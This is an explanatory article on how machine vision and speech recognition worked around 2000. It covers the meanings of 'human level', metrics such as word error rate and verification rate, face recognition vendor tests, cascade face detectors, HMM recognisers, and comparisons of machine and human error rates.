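# Machine vision and speech recognition since 2000, and when they reach human level

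## What is pattern recognition, and what would "human level" mean?

Pattern recognition is the task of matching a raw signal, such as an image or a sound recording, to the right category, identity or words. Examples include naming the animal in a photograph, deciding whether two portraits show the same person, and transcribing a telephone call. Machine vision works on images, and speech recognition works on sound.

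Around 2000, machines could read digits and take dictation in a quiet room, but people were far better at ordinary seeing and listening. *Statistical Pattern Recognition*, a January 2000 survey of the field by Jain, Duin and Mao, begins with the example of five-year-olds, most of whom can recognise letters and digits, large or small, handwritten or printed, rotated or partly hidden. After almost 50 years of research, nobody had built a general-purpose machine that could do the same.

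Pattern recognition machines are usually judged against "human level", which means performing as well as a named group of people on a stated task under stated conditions. Reports that a machine has reached human level often leave out the group, the task or the conditions.

### From numbers to names

A digital camera divides a scene into a grid of pixels and records how much red, green and blue light reaches each one. A photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is therefore a list of three million numbers. A microphone measures air pressure thousands of times a second. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech software, a three-second sentence is a list of 48,000 numbers. Neither list includes a label such as "chair" or "seven", so the machine has to work out from the numbers which object or word produced them.

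A computer can't reliably recognize objects by storing a picture of each one and looking for the closest match, because an object's pixels change with the viewpoint. If a wooden chair is photographed from the front and then from the side, a pixel that falls on the pale backrest in one picture falls on the dark wall behind it in the other. Compared pixel by pixel, the two photographs have almost nothing in common, and the front view of the chair may well match a front view of a small table more closely. Edelman (1997), in *Computational theories of object recognition*, gave this as the reason a stored snapshot is not enough. Rust (2017), in *Do rats see like we see?*, points out that distance and lighting cause the same problem, since one object can produce very different pixel patterns and different objects can produce similar ones. Even a tiny movement can change every pixel, as when a fine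 black-and-white checkerboard shifts by one square, though a person would notice nothing.

Speech poses the same problem as the chair. A man, a child and a hurried commuter may all say "seven", but the sounds differ. The child's shorter vocal tract moves the resonances of the voice to higher frequencies, the commuter drops half of the second syllable, and in a tiled bathroom the echo of the first syllable overlaps the next. Manner of speaking also affects recognition, even when the words are the same. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, describes an experiment in which people held unscripted telephone-style conversations and later read the transcripts aloud. A recogniser of the time had an error rate of 52.6% on the conversations and 28.8% on the readings.

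Researchers call a recognition system invariant if its answer stays the same when the signal changes in ways that don't matter. Invariance is easy to achieve alone, but hard to combine with the ability to tell objects apart. The average brightness of a photograph hardly changes when the chair in it is turned, but it can't distinguish a chair from a table. A measurement that captures every detail of the chair can distinguish it from all others, but no longer matches once the photographer takes a step to the left. Edelman describes invariance and discrimination as conflicting demands that a designer can meet together only through compromise or special training. Bar codes, unlike chairs, avoid the conflict because people designed them to.

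Edelman thought the field had neglected the further problem of how to tell that an unfamiliar object is a chair, which is a different task from recognising a chair seen before. A child who sees a giraffe for the first time can tell that it is a four-legged animal, despite having no stored view of that giraffe.

### Features, training and testing

The simplest speech recogniser was Radio Rex, a celluloid toy dog from the 1920s. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) calls it the first machine that recognised speech. Sound energy at about 500 hertz released a spring that moved the dog. The vowel in "Rex" has its lowest resonance at roughly that frequency, so the dog appeared to come when its owner called. Any other sound with enough energy at that frequency would also have released the spring.

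Rex had the two parts that nearly every later recogniser has, a feature and a classifier. A feature is a measurement computed from the signal, here the energy in one frequency band. A classifier is the rule that turns features into an answer, here the stiffness of the spring. Real systems use many more features. To tell a printed 0 from a printed 1, a program might measure the character's width relative to its height and how much of its ink lies in the middle. Each character becomes a point on a two-dimensional chart, with the zeros in one region and the ones in another, and the classifier is a line between them. With *d* features, the chart has *d* dimensions and the classifier is a surface instead of a line.

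In most systems, a program rather than the designer decides where the line goes, using a training set of examples with known answers. Designers then measure the result on a test set, which must contain different examples. Lippmann describes a recogniser for spoken letters of the alphabet whose training set held one recording of each letter from each of 120 people, 3,120 recordings in all. The test set held 1,560 recordings from 30 different people, and the system got 5% of them wrong. That figure is meaningful because the speakers were new. A program that merely stored all 3,120 training recordings could score perfectly on those and be useless on a new voice. The goal is generalisation, which means success on cases outside the training set.

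The number of examples needed to cover the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of features, a problem called the "curse of dimensionality". If each feature is divided into ten ranges, two features give 100 possible combinations, six give a million, and *d* features give 10^*d*. Designers therefore could not simply use all three million pixel values as features, and they put effort into finding a few good features by hand.

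Neural networks offered a way to learn the features as well. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that outputs zero unless the sum is large enough. The first layer receives the signal, each later layer receives the outputs of the one before, and the last gives a score for every possible answer. During training, a procedure compares these scores with the right answer and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for many examples. The middle layers end up computing features that nobody specified. A network with many layers is called deep. Neural networks looked less revolutionary in 2000 than they do now. Jain and colleagues observed that year that most well-known networks were equivalent or similar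 to classical statistical methods.

### Keeping score

For speech, the standard measure is the word error rate. Line up the machine's transcript with the words actually spoken, using as few corrections as possible, and count the substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I). With N words spoken,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a station announcer says "the train to Leeds leaves from platform nine at noon", and the machine outputs "the train to leads leaves from a platform nine noon". It has substituted "leads" for "Leeds", inserted "a" and deleted "at". Three errors in a ten-word announcement give a word error rate of 30%, but a passenger reading the output would still catch the train. If the only mistake had been "five" for "nine", the rate would have been 10%, but the passenger would have gone to the wrong platform.

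The rate can also exceed 100%, since nothing limits the number of inserted words. *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) found that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, sometimes got stuck repeating words, and its worst transcript had a word error rate of 2,161%. Two of the recognisers in the study output no punctuation, so leaving punctuation in the reference text raised each one's error rate by about ten percentage points. Two published error rates are comparable only if both teams cleaned up their transcripts in the same way.

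Face recognition accuracy is measured with two numbers. A verification system compares two photographs, computes a similarity score, and accepts them as one person if the score passes a threshold. A system that accepted every pair would be right about all the genuine pairs, those showing the same person, so testers first fix the false accept rate, the share of pairs showing *different* people that the system wrongly accepts. The verification rate is the share of genuine pairs it accepts at that threshold. For example, a tester might have 10,000 pairs of different people and 1,000 genuine pairs, and set the threshold so that only ten of the 10,000 pass. If 950 genuine pairs pass, the verification rate is 95% at a false accept rate of 0.1%.

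A common measure for recognizing objects in photographs is top-5 error. The system lists its five most likely labels, and the answer counts as wrong only if the correct label is not among them. Five guesses are allowed because a photograph may show several objects but carry only one label. If a photograph of a laptop on a desk is labeled "desk", a system that ranks "laptop" first has still correctly identified an object in it. Top-1 error, which counts only the first label, is stricter.

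All of these measures assume that there is one right answer, which is not always a safe assumption. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reports high levels of disagreement between people's judgements and the single "correct" labels in a set of common AI benchmarks. These benchmarks mostly tested higher-level judgement, but the paper also gives a purely visual example, the photograph of a dress whose colours people disagreed about.

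### Four things "human level" can mean

In its most modest sense, "human level" means that a machine's error rate equals that of people on a particular test. A published statement that a machine has done this is called a parity claim. The best-known parity claims concern the telephone conversations of Switchboard and the photographs of ImageNet.

A more demanding meaning of "human level" is equal performance across the everyday range of conditions. A program can easily match people's score on a test without meeting this standard. For example, a program that picks out chairs might get 97% right on 1,000 pictures from furniture catalogues, the same as people. In real homes, some chairs are half under tables, covered with coats or seen from above. On pictures like these, people might get 95% right and the program 60%. If three in ten everyday pictures are of this harder kind and the rest are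 like the catalogue pictures, people make errors on 3.6% of all pictures and the program on 14.1%, about four times as many.

Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008), in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, found a similar gap in a real benchmark. They built a deliberately crude model of the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, essentially a bank of edge detectors, with no mechanism for handling changes in position, size or pose. On Caltech101, a standard test of the time with 102 categories, it got 61% right with 15 training images per category and 67% with 30. That was well below human performance but as good as or better than the leading systems. They then tested the model on a task that looked far easier, telling cars from planes. As they increased the variation in the objects' position, size and pose, accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, and many more training images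 barely helped. The Caltech101 photographs were carefully framed and their backgrounds tended to match the categories, so a model could score well without being able to recognize objects across such variation.

Human level can also mean making the *same mistakes*. Researchers measure this with error consistency, written κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here is the share of images that two observers both get right or both get wrong. If a person and a machine each misjudge 10 out of 100 images, they would agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If four of the images they misjudge are the same, they agree on 88%, and κ is 0.33. If all ten are the same, κ is 1.

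*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 people and a large set of vision models on photographs with strange artificial distortions. The best models matched or beat the best people, yet error consistency between people and models ranged only from 0 to 0.4. Some of that shortfall might be noise in individual observers' responses, so it is more useful to compare this figure with the error consistency between people. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on another collection of distorted images and found that no model came close to the agreement between one person and another.

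If the score is good, it may not matter for plain transcription whether a machine makes the same kinds of errors as people. De Oliveira and colleagues note that speech recognition aims at the best possible result, not at imitating people. The kind of error matters more when somebody has to check the output. Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, compared native British listeners with Whisper and another recogniser in noise. When listeners could not make out a sentence, they tended to write down fragments, which at least show the reader that something is missing. Whisper tended to produce a complete, grammatical sentence with wrong words filling the gaps.

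Finally, human level could mean learning from as few examples as a person does. The largest Whisper model in that study outperformed the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it matched them. But it was trained on more than 500 years of nonstop speech, according to UZH News' *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*. In 2003, Moore estimated in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* that a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours of speech, or little more than one year nonstop. He extrapolated the error curves of recognisers at the time and found that, with 10,000 hours of training, they would still get 10% to 20% of words wrong. They would need between 600,000 and 10 million hours to get close to zero errors. Five hundred years is about 4.4 million hours, so Whisper was far from human level in this sense.

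Estimates for vision have been much less stable. *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (2021) estimated that human-level accuracy on ImageNet would require a million to a billion years of natural video. *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (2023) estimated 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years, for a larger model with higher-resolution images. Both figures are extrapolations; the later study used at most 5,000 hours of training video. The estimate fell more than 400,000-fold in two years, which suggests that such numbers depend on the methods used at the time.

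It is also hard to say what counts as one example for a person. People can recognise a new face at a different size after seeing it once, as *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision* notes, but they also draw on evolution and years of looking at other faces. But Moore noted that children learn to recognise speech without transcripts, which presumably makes their task harder than the machine's.

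### Which people?

Each of these meanings needs a human baseline, the score people get on the same test, and that score depends on which people take it. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object that AI researchers tend to use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. They propose placing machines on a scale that reflects the whole world's population. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the machine. That seems sensible for everyday seeing and hearing, but it sets a low standard for naming dog breeds, of which ImageNet has more than a hundred, so experts are a more interesting comparison there.

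The differences are substantial. In one test that Lippmann reports, native English speakers got 2.6% of the words wrong in sentences read from the *Wall Street Journal*, while Dutch listeners got 7.4% wrong. Whether a machine with a 5% error rate did better than people would have depended on which group it was compared with. In another test, individual listeners averaged 1.9% errors, but a majority vote among three of them had an error rate of only 0.5%. A machine with a 1% error rate would have done better than the average listener but worse than the majority vote.

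## How well could machines see around 2000?

Around 2000, machine vision worked well on a few tasks where the lighting and viewpoint varied little and there were few possible answers. One was reading handwritten digits, where there are only ten possible answers and the marks are flat and darker than the paper. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described a cheque reader with record accuracy on business and personal cheques. It was already in commercial use and read several million cheques a day.

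A convolutional network, a kind of neural network designed for images, read the characters. In an ordinary network, each first-layer unit has its own weight for every pixel, so a network that has learned to detect a horizontal stroke at the top of the image has to learn it again for the middle. A convolutional network applies one small grid of weights, say 5 by 5, at every position. On an image of 32 by 32 pixels, the grid fits in 784 positions. Separate weights for each position would total 19,600, but the shared grid needs only 25. This produces a map of where the stroke occurs. The network makes several such maps, shrinks them so that small shifts in position matter less, and applies new grids to the shrunken maps to find combinations of strokes, such as the corner of a 7. The best networks of this kind misread fewer than 1% of isolated digits.

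Motorways are fairly predictable, with painted lines and gentle curves. In 1995 Navlab 5, a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University, steered itself for about 98% of a drive across the United States while researchers worked the accelerator and brakes. That year a Mercedes from Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich drove itself most of the way to Denmark. Staying in a lane mainly requires locating it, so neither vehicle had to identify the objects it passed.

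### Matching a model to edges

For most of the four decades before 2000, researchers tried to make computers recognise solid objects by their geometry. *Object Recognition in the Geometric Era*, a retrospective by Mundy, who built several such systems, begins with the "blocks world", in which every object had flat faces and stood on a plain background. At the high point of this work, a robot at MIT looked at a structure made of blocks and built a copy from an unsorted pile. Mundy could not readily think of a similar achievement by a modern recognition system. But the blocks world had no curved surfaces, moving parts or foliage.

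Later systems looked for known objects in real photographs. In one method, which Dan Huttenlocher and Shimon Ullman called alignment, a program looking for a particular type of aircraft starts with a three-dimensional model of it that someone has built by hand. The program finds edges in the photograph, which are places where the brightness changes sharply, and marks corners and other distinctive points. It then picks three of these points and guesses that they are, for example, the nose and the two wingtips.

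That guess is enough to calculate how the aircraft is positioned. A simplified model of the camera has six unknowns: two angles of tilt, a rotation within the image, a horizontal position, a vertical position and a scale. Three image points have two coordinates each, which gives six equations. The program can then work out where the rest of the aircraft model should appear and check whether the image has edges there. If enough edges match, it reports an aircraft. Otherwise it tries another guess.

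The number of guesses grows as *Mn*³, where *M* is the number of point triples on the model and *n* is the number of points in the image. With 100 image points, that is about a million guesses for each triple on the model. Mundy and Dan Thompson reduced the exponent to two by using pairs of corners instead of triples of points. Each possible match between a pair in the image and a pair on the model voted for a position of the aircraft. Correct matches all vote for the same position, while the votes from wrong matches usually scatter. The system detected aircraft at airfields with 99% accuracy.

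Airfields suited the method because they have plain backgrounds and little that hides the aircraft. Even there, when Mundy and Thompson relaxed the rule on how closely the votes had to agree, the program reported aircraft that were not there. In one case, the edges of a bright pavement lay where the edges of an aircraft's wings would have been.

### Why the field turned to statistics

The geometric approach depended on finding an object's edges, and that often failed. If light falls equally on two adjoining faces of a box, the edge between them doesn't show up in the image. A tree behind the box produces edges everywhere. Each object also needed its own hand-built model. Mundy shows a model of a tank, for use with radar images, that has thousands of surfaces.

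Around 1990, many researchers hoped to avoid hand-built models by using geometric invariants, measurements that stay the same from every viewpoint. For example, if three rivets lie in a straight line on a distant aircraft, the ratio of the gaps between them is the same in every photograph. Several researchers independently proved that general three-dimensional shapes have no such invariants in a single view, although some special classes do, including vases and other objects with rotational symmetry. By 1995 the best systems could reliably recognise about half a dozen objects in somewhat cluttered scenes. Mundy recalls that researchers increasingly realised more invariants would not help much, because progress depended on better ways of finding outlines, which had advanced little since the early 1980s.

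Meanwhile, Shree Nayar had built a system that stored images of each object from many viewpoints and under many lighting conditions, and needed no outlines or geometric model. Edelman had objected that a new view may match none of the stored snapshots. Nayar's system reduced this problem by storing very many views and filling in the gaps between them. It used statistics to find the few combinations of pixels that varied most across the collection, and described each image by those combinations alone. As an object turns, its description traces a smooth path. The program recognised the object in a new image by finding the nearest path, and the nearest point on that path showed which way the object was facing.

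Supporters of geometry expected this approach to fail when something partly hid the object. In 1996 researchers compared Nayar's statistical system with MORSE, which used invariants, on objects with rotational symmetry. Neither was clearly more accurate, and both worked when a little of the object was hidden but did badly when a lot was. But Nayar's system could learn a new object automatically from pictures, and in Mundy's account this made it so attractive.

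Matching local features worked better for partly hidden objects than comparing whole images. A program finds hundreds of small, distinctive patches, such as the corner of a printed letter on a cereal box, and describes each one in a way that changes little with size, rotation or brightness. It matches them against stored patches and keeps only groups of matches that fit a single position of the object. If a jug hides half of the box, the patches on the other half still match. Cordelia Schmid and Roger Mohr showed that this worked, and David Lowe's 1999 version, SIFT, became the best known. Another system indexed the roughly 100,000 frames of a feature film, so that a user could select an object in one frame and find it in the others within seconds.

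These methods still used some geometry, to check that the matches fitted together in space. Mundy was certain that geometric descriptions of objects would soon return.

### Finding a face

Face detection was the other great success of statistical methods. It means finding the faces in an image, without identifying whose they are. The usual approach was to slide a small window over the image, at many positions and sizes, and have a trained classifier decide whether each window contained a face. Henry Rowley and colleagues did this with neural networks in the 1990s, and Schneiderman and Kanade published a statistical detector for faces and cars in 2000.

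Jim Rehg of Georgia Tech told a 2003 workshop that an image may contain millions of face-sized windows, only a few of which show a face, according to Ponce's workshop report, *Designing Tomorrow's Category-Level 3D Object Recognition Systems*. A classifier that wrongly accepts one in a thousand windows without a face would therefore report thousands of false faces in such an image. A classifier also has to be very fast to check so many windows.

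Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection Using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, solved both problems well enough to process 15 frames of video per second, with detection rates comparable to those of the best earlier systems. Their features are differences in brightness between neighbouring rectangles. For example, the band across a person's eyes is usually darker than the band across the cheeks below. To calculate such differences quickly, the program first makes a table, the "integral image", that records for each pixel the total brightness of everything above it and to its left. The total for any rectangle then takes only four entries:

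rectangle total = bottom right − top right − bottom left + top left

A large rectangle therefore takes no longer than a small one.

There are too many possible rectangle features to use them all, so a learning method called AdaBoost selects a few. It picks the feature that best separates the training faces from the other training images, gives more weight to the examples that feature misclassified, and then picks the next feature to do well on the reweighted examples. After several rounds, the selected features vote on each window, and the votes of more accurate features count more.

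The program arranges these classifiers in a sequence called a cascade. The first uses very few features and rejects windows that are obviously not faces, such as patches of sky. Only the windows that pass go on to the second classifier, and so on. Viola and Jones, in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, point out that each stage has to keep nearly all the faces but can let through a fair number of other windows. Suppose each of 20 stages passes 99.5% of the faces that reach it and 50% of everything else. The cascade then passes 0.995²⁰, or about 90%, of the faces, but only 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, of the other windows. Most windows are rejected in the first one or two stages, so the program spends little time on them.

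People still chose what kind of features to use. Rehg and colleagues replaced the cascade's training procedure with one about 100 times faster and got classifiers of similar quality. They took this as evidence that the cascade's success came mainly from its set of features.

### Whose face is it?

Identifying whose face was in a picture was harder. The US government tested commercial face recognition systems in 2000 and 2002, and the results show in unusual detail which conditions the systems could handle.

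In 2000, Blackburn, Bone and Phillips gave each face recognition company 13,872 images and 72 hours to compare every image with every other (*Evaluation Report*, 2001). When the photographs of a person were about a year apart, the best system picked the right person out of about 227 only 55% of the time. If the stored photographs came from a room with ordinary overhead lighting, this fell to 35%. Turning the head by up to 25 degrees made little difference, but accuracy dropped sharply beyond 40 degrees.

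A smaller trial with three live people shows how much the stored photographs mattered. The systems first had to recognise these people from staff badge pictures. Without backlighting, Lau Technologies' system found no match in any of its 26 attempts to identify them. The company then took new pictures of the same people in the test room with its own equipment, and the system got all 26 attempts right. The people walked towards the camera in the first trial and stood still in the second, but Blackburn and colleagues attribute the difference to the pictures. Three of the five systems in the second trial also tried to identify a person from a photograph held in front of his face.

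The main test in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* (Phillips, Grother and colleagues, 2003) was much larger, with 121,589 images of 37,437 people from the State Department's archive of Mexican visa photographs. None of the eight companies that took part in it had seen the images before. At a false accept rate of 1%, the two best systems verified 90% of genuine pairs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) puts the figure for 2000 at 80%, so the share of genuine pairs rejected had halved in two years. At a stricter false accept rate of 0.1%, the two systems verified 82%.

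Visa photographs have plain backgrounds and controlled lighting. A separate test compared new photographs with indoor portraits of 787 people taken the same day. The best system's verification rate was 95% for new photographs taken indoors and 54% for those taken outdoors. Changes in ordinary indoor lighting made little difference to the best systems, so daylight was the main problem. Phillips and colleagues found that comparing outdoor photographs from different days with each other gave no better results than comparing outdoor photographs with indoor ones.

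Identification, unlike verification, means searching a whole database for the right person, so it gets harder as the database grows. The best system ranked the right person first 85% of the time with 800 people in the database, 83% with 1,600 and 73% with 37,437. Each doubling of the database lowered accuracy by two to three percentage points.

A watch list is harder still, because most of the people who pass the camera are not on it. With 25 people on the list and a false alarm rate of 1%, the best system detected and correctly identified 77% of the listed people. With 3,000 people on the list, that fell to 56%. At the same false alarm rate, an airport with 50,000 passengers a day and a list of 3,000 would have about 500 false alarms a day and miss nearly half of the listed people.

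The three best systems were better at identifying older people, averaging 74% for those aged 38 to 42 and 62% for those aged 18 to 22. They also did better on men than on women, though this gap was smaller among older people. Identification rates fell by about five percentage points for each year between the two photographs.

Some of these weaknesses were easier to fix than others. One system identified only 26% of 87 people photographed with their heads turned 45 degrees to the side. Volker Blanz and Thomas Vetter's program fitted a three-dimensional model of a face to each photograph and redrew the face from the front. With the redrawn pictures, the same system identified 84%, even though its makers had not adapted it to them. This justified Mundy's confidence in geometry, at least when combined with statistics. *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Supplemental Report* (Grother, 2004) describes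 a verification rate of 99.7% at 1% false matches, reached by combining the scores of three systems and several photographs of each person. Phillips, Grother and Micheals later reported that by 2006, tests with studio-like lighting had found error rates below 1% at a false accept rate of 0.1%.

The systems reached a 90% verification rate only for cooperative people in good light. Neither the 2000 nor the 2002 test had people match the same photographs, so the results can't show how far the systems were from human level.

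### Ordinary objects

For everyday objects, the gap between machines and people was obvious without a test. In the report on the 2003 workshop in Taormina, Sicily, where Rehg spoke, Ponce wrote that despite 40 years of research, recognition systems were still largely unable to handle the many ways common objects can look in typical images. The workshop's 40 participants included Lowe, Mundy, Schmid, Ullman and LeCun.

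People seem to learn categories before they learn to tell individuals apart, and a child can recognise dogs, cats and horses by the age of three. For machines, recognising an individual object was much easier than recognising a category. The programs that recognised categories could handle only a few, all of nearly flat objects.

Local features help to explain the difference. A mug with a printed flower has the same flower in every photograph, so a program can look for matching patches. Another mug may have a different picture or none, so those patches won't match. Category programs therefore looked for typical patches in a flexible arrangement. A face, for example, might be two eye patches above a mouth patch, with distances that could vary a little. This works less well for mugs, which have little in common except their shape. The workshop's panel on categories called the neglect of shape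 a major limitation, since people can recognise many categories from an outline alone.

Another panel debated whether people should design the features or the machine should learn them. Hand-designed features could be used with proven statistical tools and had worked for faces and cars, usually with hundreds or thousands of training examples. But a fixed list of measurements can't easily account for one object being in front of another. A system that learns its features can in principle discard whatever doesn't help distinguish the categories. The panel cited LeCun's convolutional networks and related work by Geoffrey Hinton as examples. The consensus was that classifying fixed features would not be enough, and that learning and vision needed closer integration.

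LeCun presented results supporting the second approach. He, Fu Jie Huang and Léon Bottou had photographed 50 toys from many angles under six kinds of lighting. The toys were ten each of four-legged animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars, all painted one colour so that only shape could identify them. The systems trained on five toys from each category and then classified the other five, so they had to recognise categories rather than toys they had already seen. On plain backgrounds, a simple linear classifier got 30.2% of the images wrong. A method that looked for the most similar training image got 18.4% wrong, and the best result from a support vector machine, one of the leading classifiers of the time, was 12.9%. A convolutional network got 6.6% wrong.

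The researchers then shifted, rotated and resized the toys, changed the brightness and put natural textures behind them. They also added a sixth category for images with no toy. The crude model that Pinto and colleagues tested a few years later failed when images varied in this way, but the convolutional network got only 7.1% wrong, mostly by confusing trucks with cars. It had 12 times as many training images as before. The linear classifier got 30.6% wrong, and the other two methods were too slow to run on so many images.

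This was strong evidence for learned features, but five kinds of toy are far fewer than the thousands of categories that people know. The panels doubted that scaling up would be enough to reach thousands. They thought that 1,000 categories would require training on unlabelled images, and that it was unreasonable to expect a classifier to handle even hundreds as a flat list, without a hierarchy that groups cats and dogs as animals. They also objected that existing methods might need complete retraining for each new category. Nine years later, a convolutional network learned a flat list of 1,000 categories from labelled photographs.

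## How well could machines recognise speech around 2000?

Around 2000, nearly all speech researchers had settled on one method, built around the hidden Markov model, while vision researchers were still debating geometry, stored views and learned features. The model treats speech as a chain of unseen states that emit sounds. Fred Jelinek's team at IBM laid the method's foundations in the 1970s. Gales and Young (2008) reported in *The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition* that almost all large-vocabulary recognisers still used such models, but deep neural networks replaced them in the following years.

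Even with this method, the best recognisers of 2000 got about a quarter of the words in telephone conversations wrong.

### How a recogniser worked

The recogniser first divided the recording into short overlapping slices, one every 10 milliseconds. For each slice, it measured the energy in about two dozen frequency bands, narrow at low frequencies and wider at high ones, roughly matching the resolution of the human ear. It reduced these measurements to 13 numbers, then added how fast each number was changing and how fast that change was changing, giving 39 in total. A three-second sentence became 300 slices of 39 numbers, or 11,700 instead of the 48,000 in the recording.

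The next step was to work out which speech sounds could have produced these slices. *Statistical Modelling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)* (Young, 2001) describes the standard design. English has about 45 basic sounds, called phones, and a pronouncing dictionary lists the phones in each word. Each phone has a small hidden Markov model with three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. With each new slice, the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, with probabilities learned from training recordings. If a speaker draws out the first vowel of "seven", the vowel's model stays in its middle state for longer, so it can handle both slow and fast speech. The states are called "hidden" because the recording doesn't show which state produced each slice.

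Each state also needs a description of the sounds it produces. The simplest would be one Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on a typical set of 39 numbers. But voices differ, so designers usually gave each state a mixture of 10 to 32 Gaussians. How well a slice *y* fits state *j* is then

b_j(y) = c₁N₁(y) + c₂N₂(y) + … + c_M N_M(y)

where each N is one of the Gaussians and the weights c add up to 1. To score a possible path through the states, the recogniser multiplies these values for all the slices, together with the probability of each stay or move.

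Neighbouring sounds complicate this. The dictionary gives "mood" and "cool" the same vowel, but the consonants around it make it sound quite different in each word. Designers therefore modelled each phone separately for each possible pair of neighbours. With 45 phones, that makes 45³, or 91,125, combinations. Many of these rarely or never occur in the training recordings, so a program grouped similar states and let each group share one mixture. In *New Features in the CU-HTK System for Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech*, Hain, Woodland and colleagues describe a Cambridge University recogniser from 2000 that had 6,165 of these shared states with 16 Gaussians each, or almost 100,000 Gaussians in total. They trained it on 265 hours of speech.

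### "Thick" or "sick"?

Everything so far belongs to the acoustic model, which estimates how probable the recorded sounds would be if the speaker had said certain words. A second component, the language model, estimates how probable the words are in the first place. The recogniser looks for the sequence of words with the highest value of

p(sounds | words) × p(words)

The usual language model was a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two words before it. To train one, a program counts three-word sequences in a large collection of text. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows more than 10¹⁴ such sequences, so most of them never appear in the text. The model uses counts of word pairs or single words for those.

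Suppose a caller says "we drove through a thick fog". Telephone lines of the time cut off the high frequencies that help to distinguish "th" from "s", so the acoustic model might give "sick" a score of 0.6 and "thick" only 0.2. (Real scores are much smaller, but only their ratio matters.) Suppose also that in the training text, the word after "through a" is "thick" once in 1,000 times and "sick" once in 50,000 times. Then

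thick: 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002

sick: 0.6 × 0.00002 = 0.000012

"Thick" scores about 17 times higher than "sick", even though "sick" matched the sound better. The drawback is that if someone really did say "a sick fog", the transcript would probably read "a thick fog".

A vocabulary of 50,000 words can form about 10⁴⁷ different ten-word sequences, too many for the recogniser to score each one in this way. It therefore goes through the recording slice by slice and extends many partial sentences at once. If two of them reach the same state at the same time and the language model would treat them alike from then on, the program drops the one with the lower score, because it can never overtake the other. It also drops any partial sentence whose score falls far below the current best. This second shortcut can lose the correct sentence, which may score poorly at first, but the search would take far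 too long without it.

### Machines against people

The best evidence on how these recognisers compared with people is Lippmann's 1997 review, which collected results on six sets of recordings. The table shows error rates for its main comparisons. For digits, an error is a string with at least one mistake, and for keywords it is a missed occurrence.

| Test | Machine | People |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits | 0.72% | 0.009% |
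| Spoken letters | 5% | 1.6% |
| Queries to a naval database | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Business news, close microphone | 6.6% | about 0.4% |
| Business news, cheap desk microphone | about 24% | 0.8% |
| *Wall Street Journal* sentences in car noise | 12.8% | about 1% |
| Switchboard conversations | 43% | 4% |
| Keywords in Switchboard conversations | 31.1% | 7.4% |

Machines made more errors than people in every comparison, usually at least ten times as many. The machine error rate was 60 times higher on Switchboard than on digits, but even on digits it was far above the human rate. The gap was smaller in a European test of *Wall Street Journal* sentences read in quiet. Three recognisers averaged 12.6% errors, about five times the rate of native listeners. A fourth, tested only on American speakers, made 5.2% errors, twice the human rate.

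Some of the human figures are less reliable than they look. The 0.009% for digits comes from a study in which 26 listeners, paid a bonus for accuracy, heard a degraded version of the recordings. Three listeners then heard the original sound, but only for the 70 items that somebody had got wrong in the degraded version. The figure therefore rests on the assumption that they would have made no mistakes on the other 25,000. Even on the degraded recordings, listeners misheard 0.105% of the strings, a seventh of the machine's error rate on undegraded ones. For the naval queries, such as "List all cruisers and their fleet identifications", the human score comes from a single listener, who missed three words out of 2,561.

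Lippmann got the 4% figure for Switchboard from a personal communication. It is the average error of individual transcribers, many of them court reporters or temporary staff. Their work was compared with a transcript that linguists and speech scientists had checked by listening repeatedly and voting on difficult passages. The figure shows roughly how well people could transcribe these calls, but it didn't come from a controlled listening test.

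Lippmann also points out that the comparisons make both machines and people look better than they were. Each machine score is the best that any recogniser had achieved on those recordings, and no single recogniser could have achieved them all. Designers tuned their systems to each test by restricting the vocabulary and training under similar conditions, and a system tuned for one test usually did worse on another. Experimenters often let people listen several times, corrected spellings such as "Fanny May" for "Fannie Mae", and sometimes counted the majority vote of three listeners, as in the two rows for business news. Corrections and voting could each halve the human error rate. But halving or doubling an error rate makes little difference to gaps of this size, except perhaps for the letters. The machine had the easier task in that test because it was given letters one at a time, whereas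 people heard them run together.

### Nonsense syllables

Lippmann's most telling evidence suggests that most of the gap isn't due to people knowing far more about language and the world than a trigram model does. People make very few errors even when they listen to nonsense, where they can't guess a word from its context.

In 1929, Harvey Fletcher and John Steinberg of Bell Laboratories reported that trained listeners in a quiet room got only 2% of random consonant-vowel-consonant syllables wrong. In a 1981 experiment by Lippmann and two colleagues, people with little training heard sentences with random words in fixed slots, such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive", and got 2% of the inserted words wrong.

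The nearest equivalent for a machine is to switch off its language model, so that every word is equally likely at every point. One of the best recognisers for the naval queries then got 17% of the words wrong, although its vocabulary had only 1,000 words. A list of which words could follow each other cut its error rate to 3.6%, making up for its poor recognition of words from sound alone.

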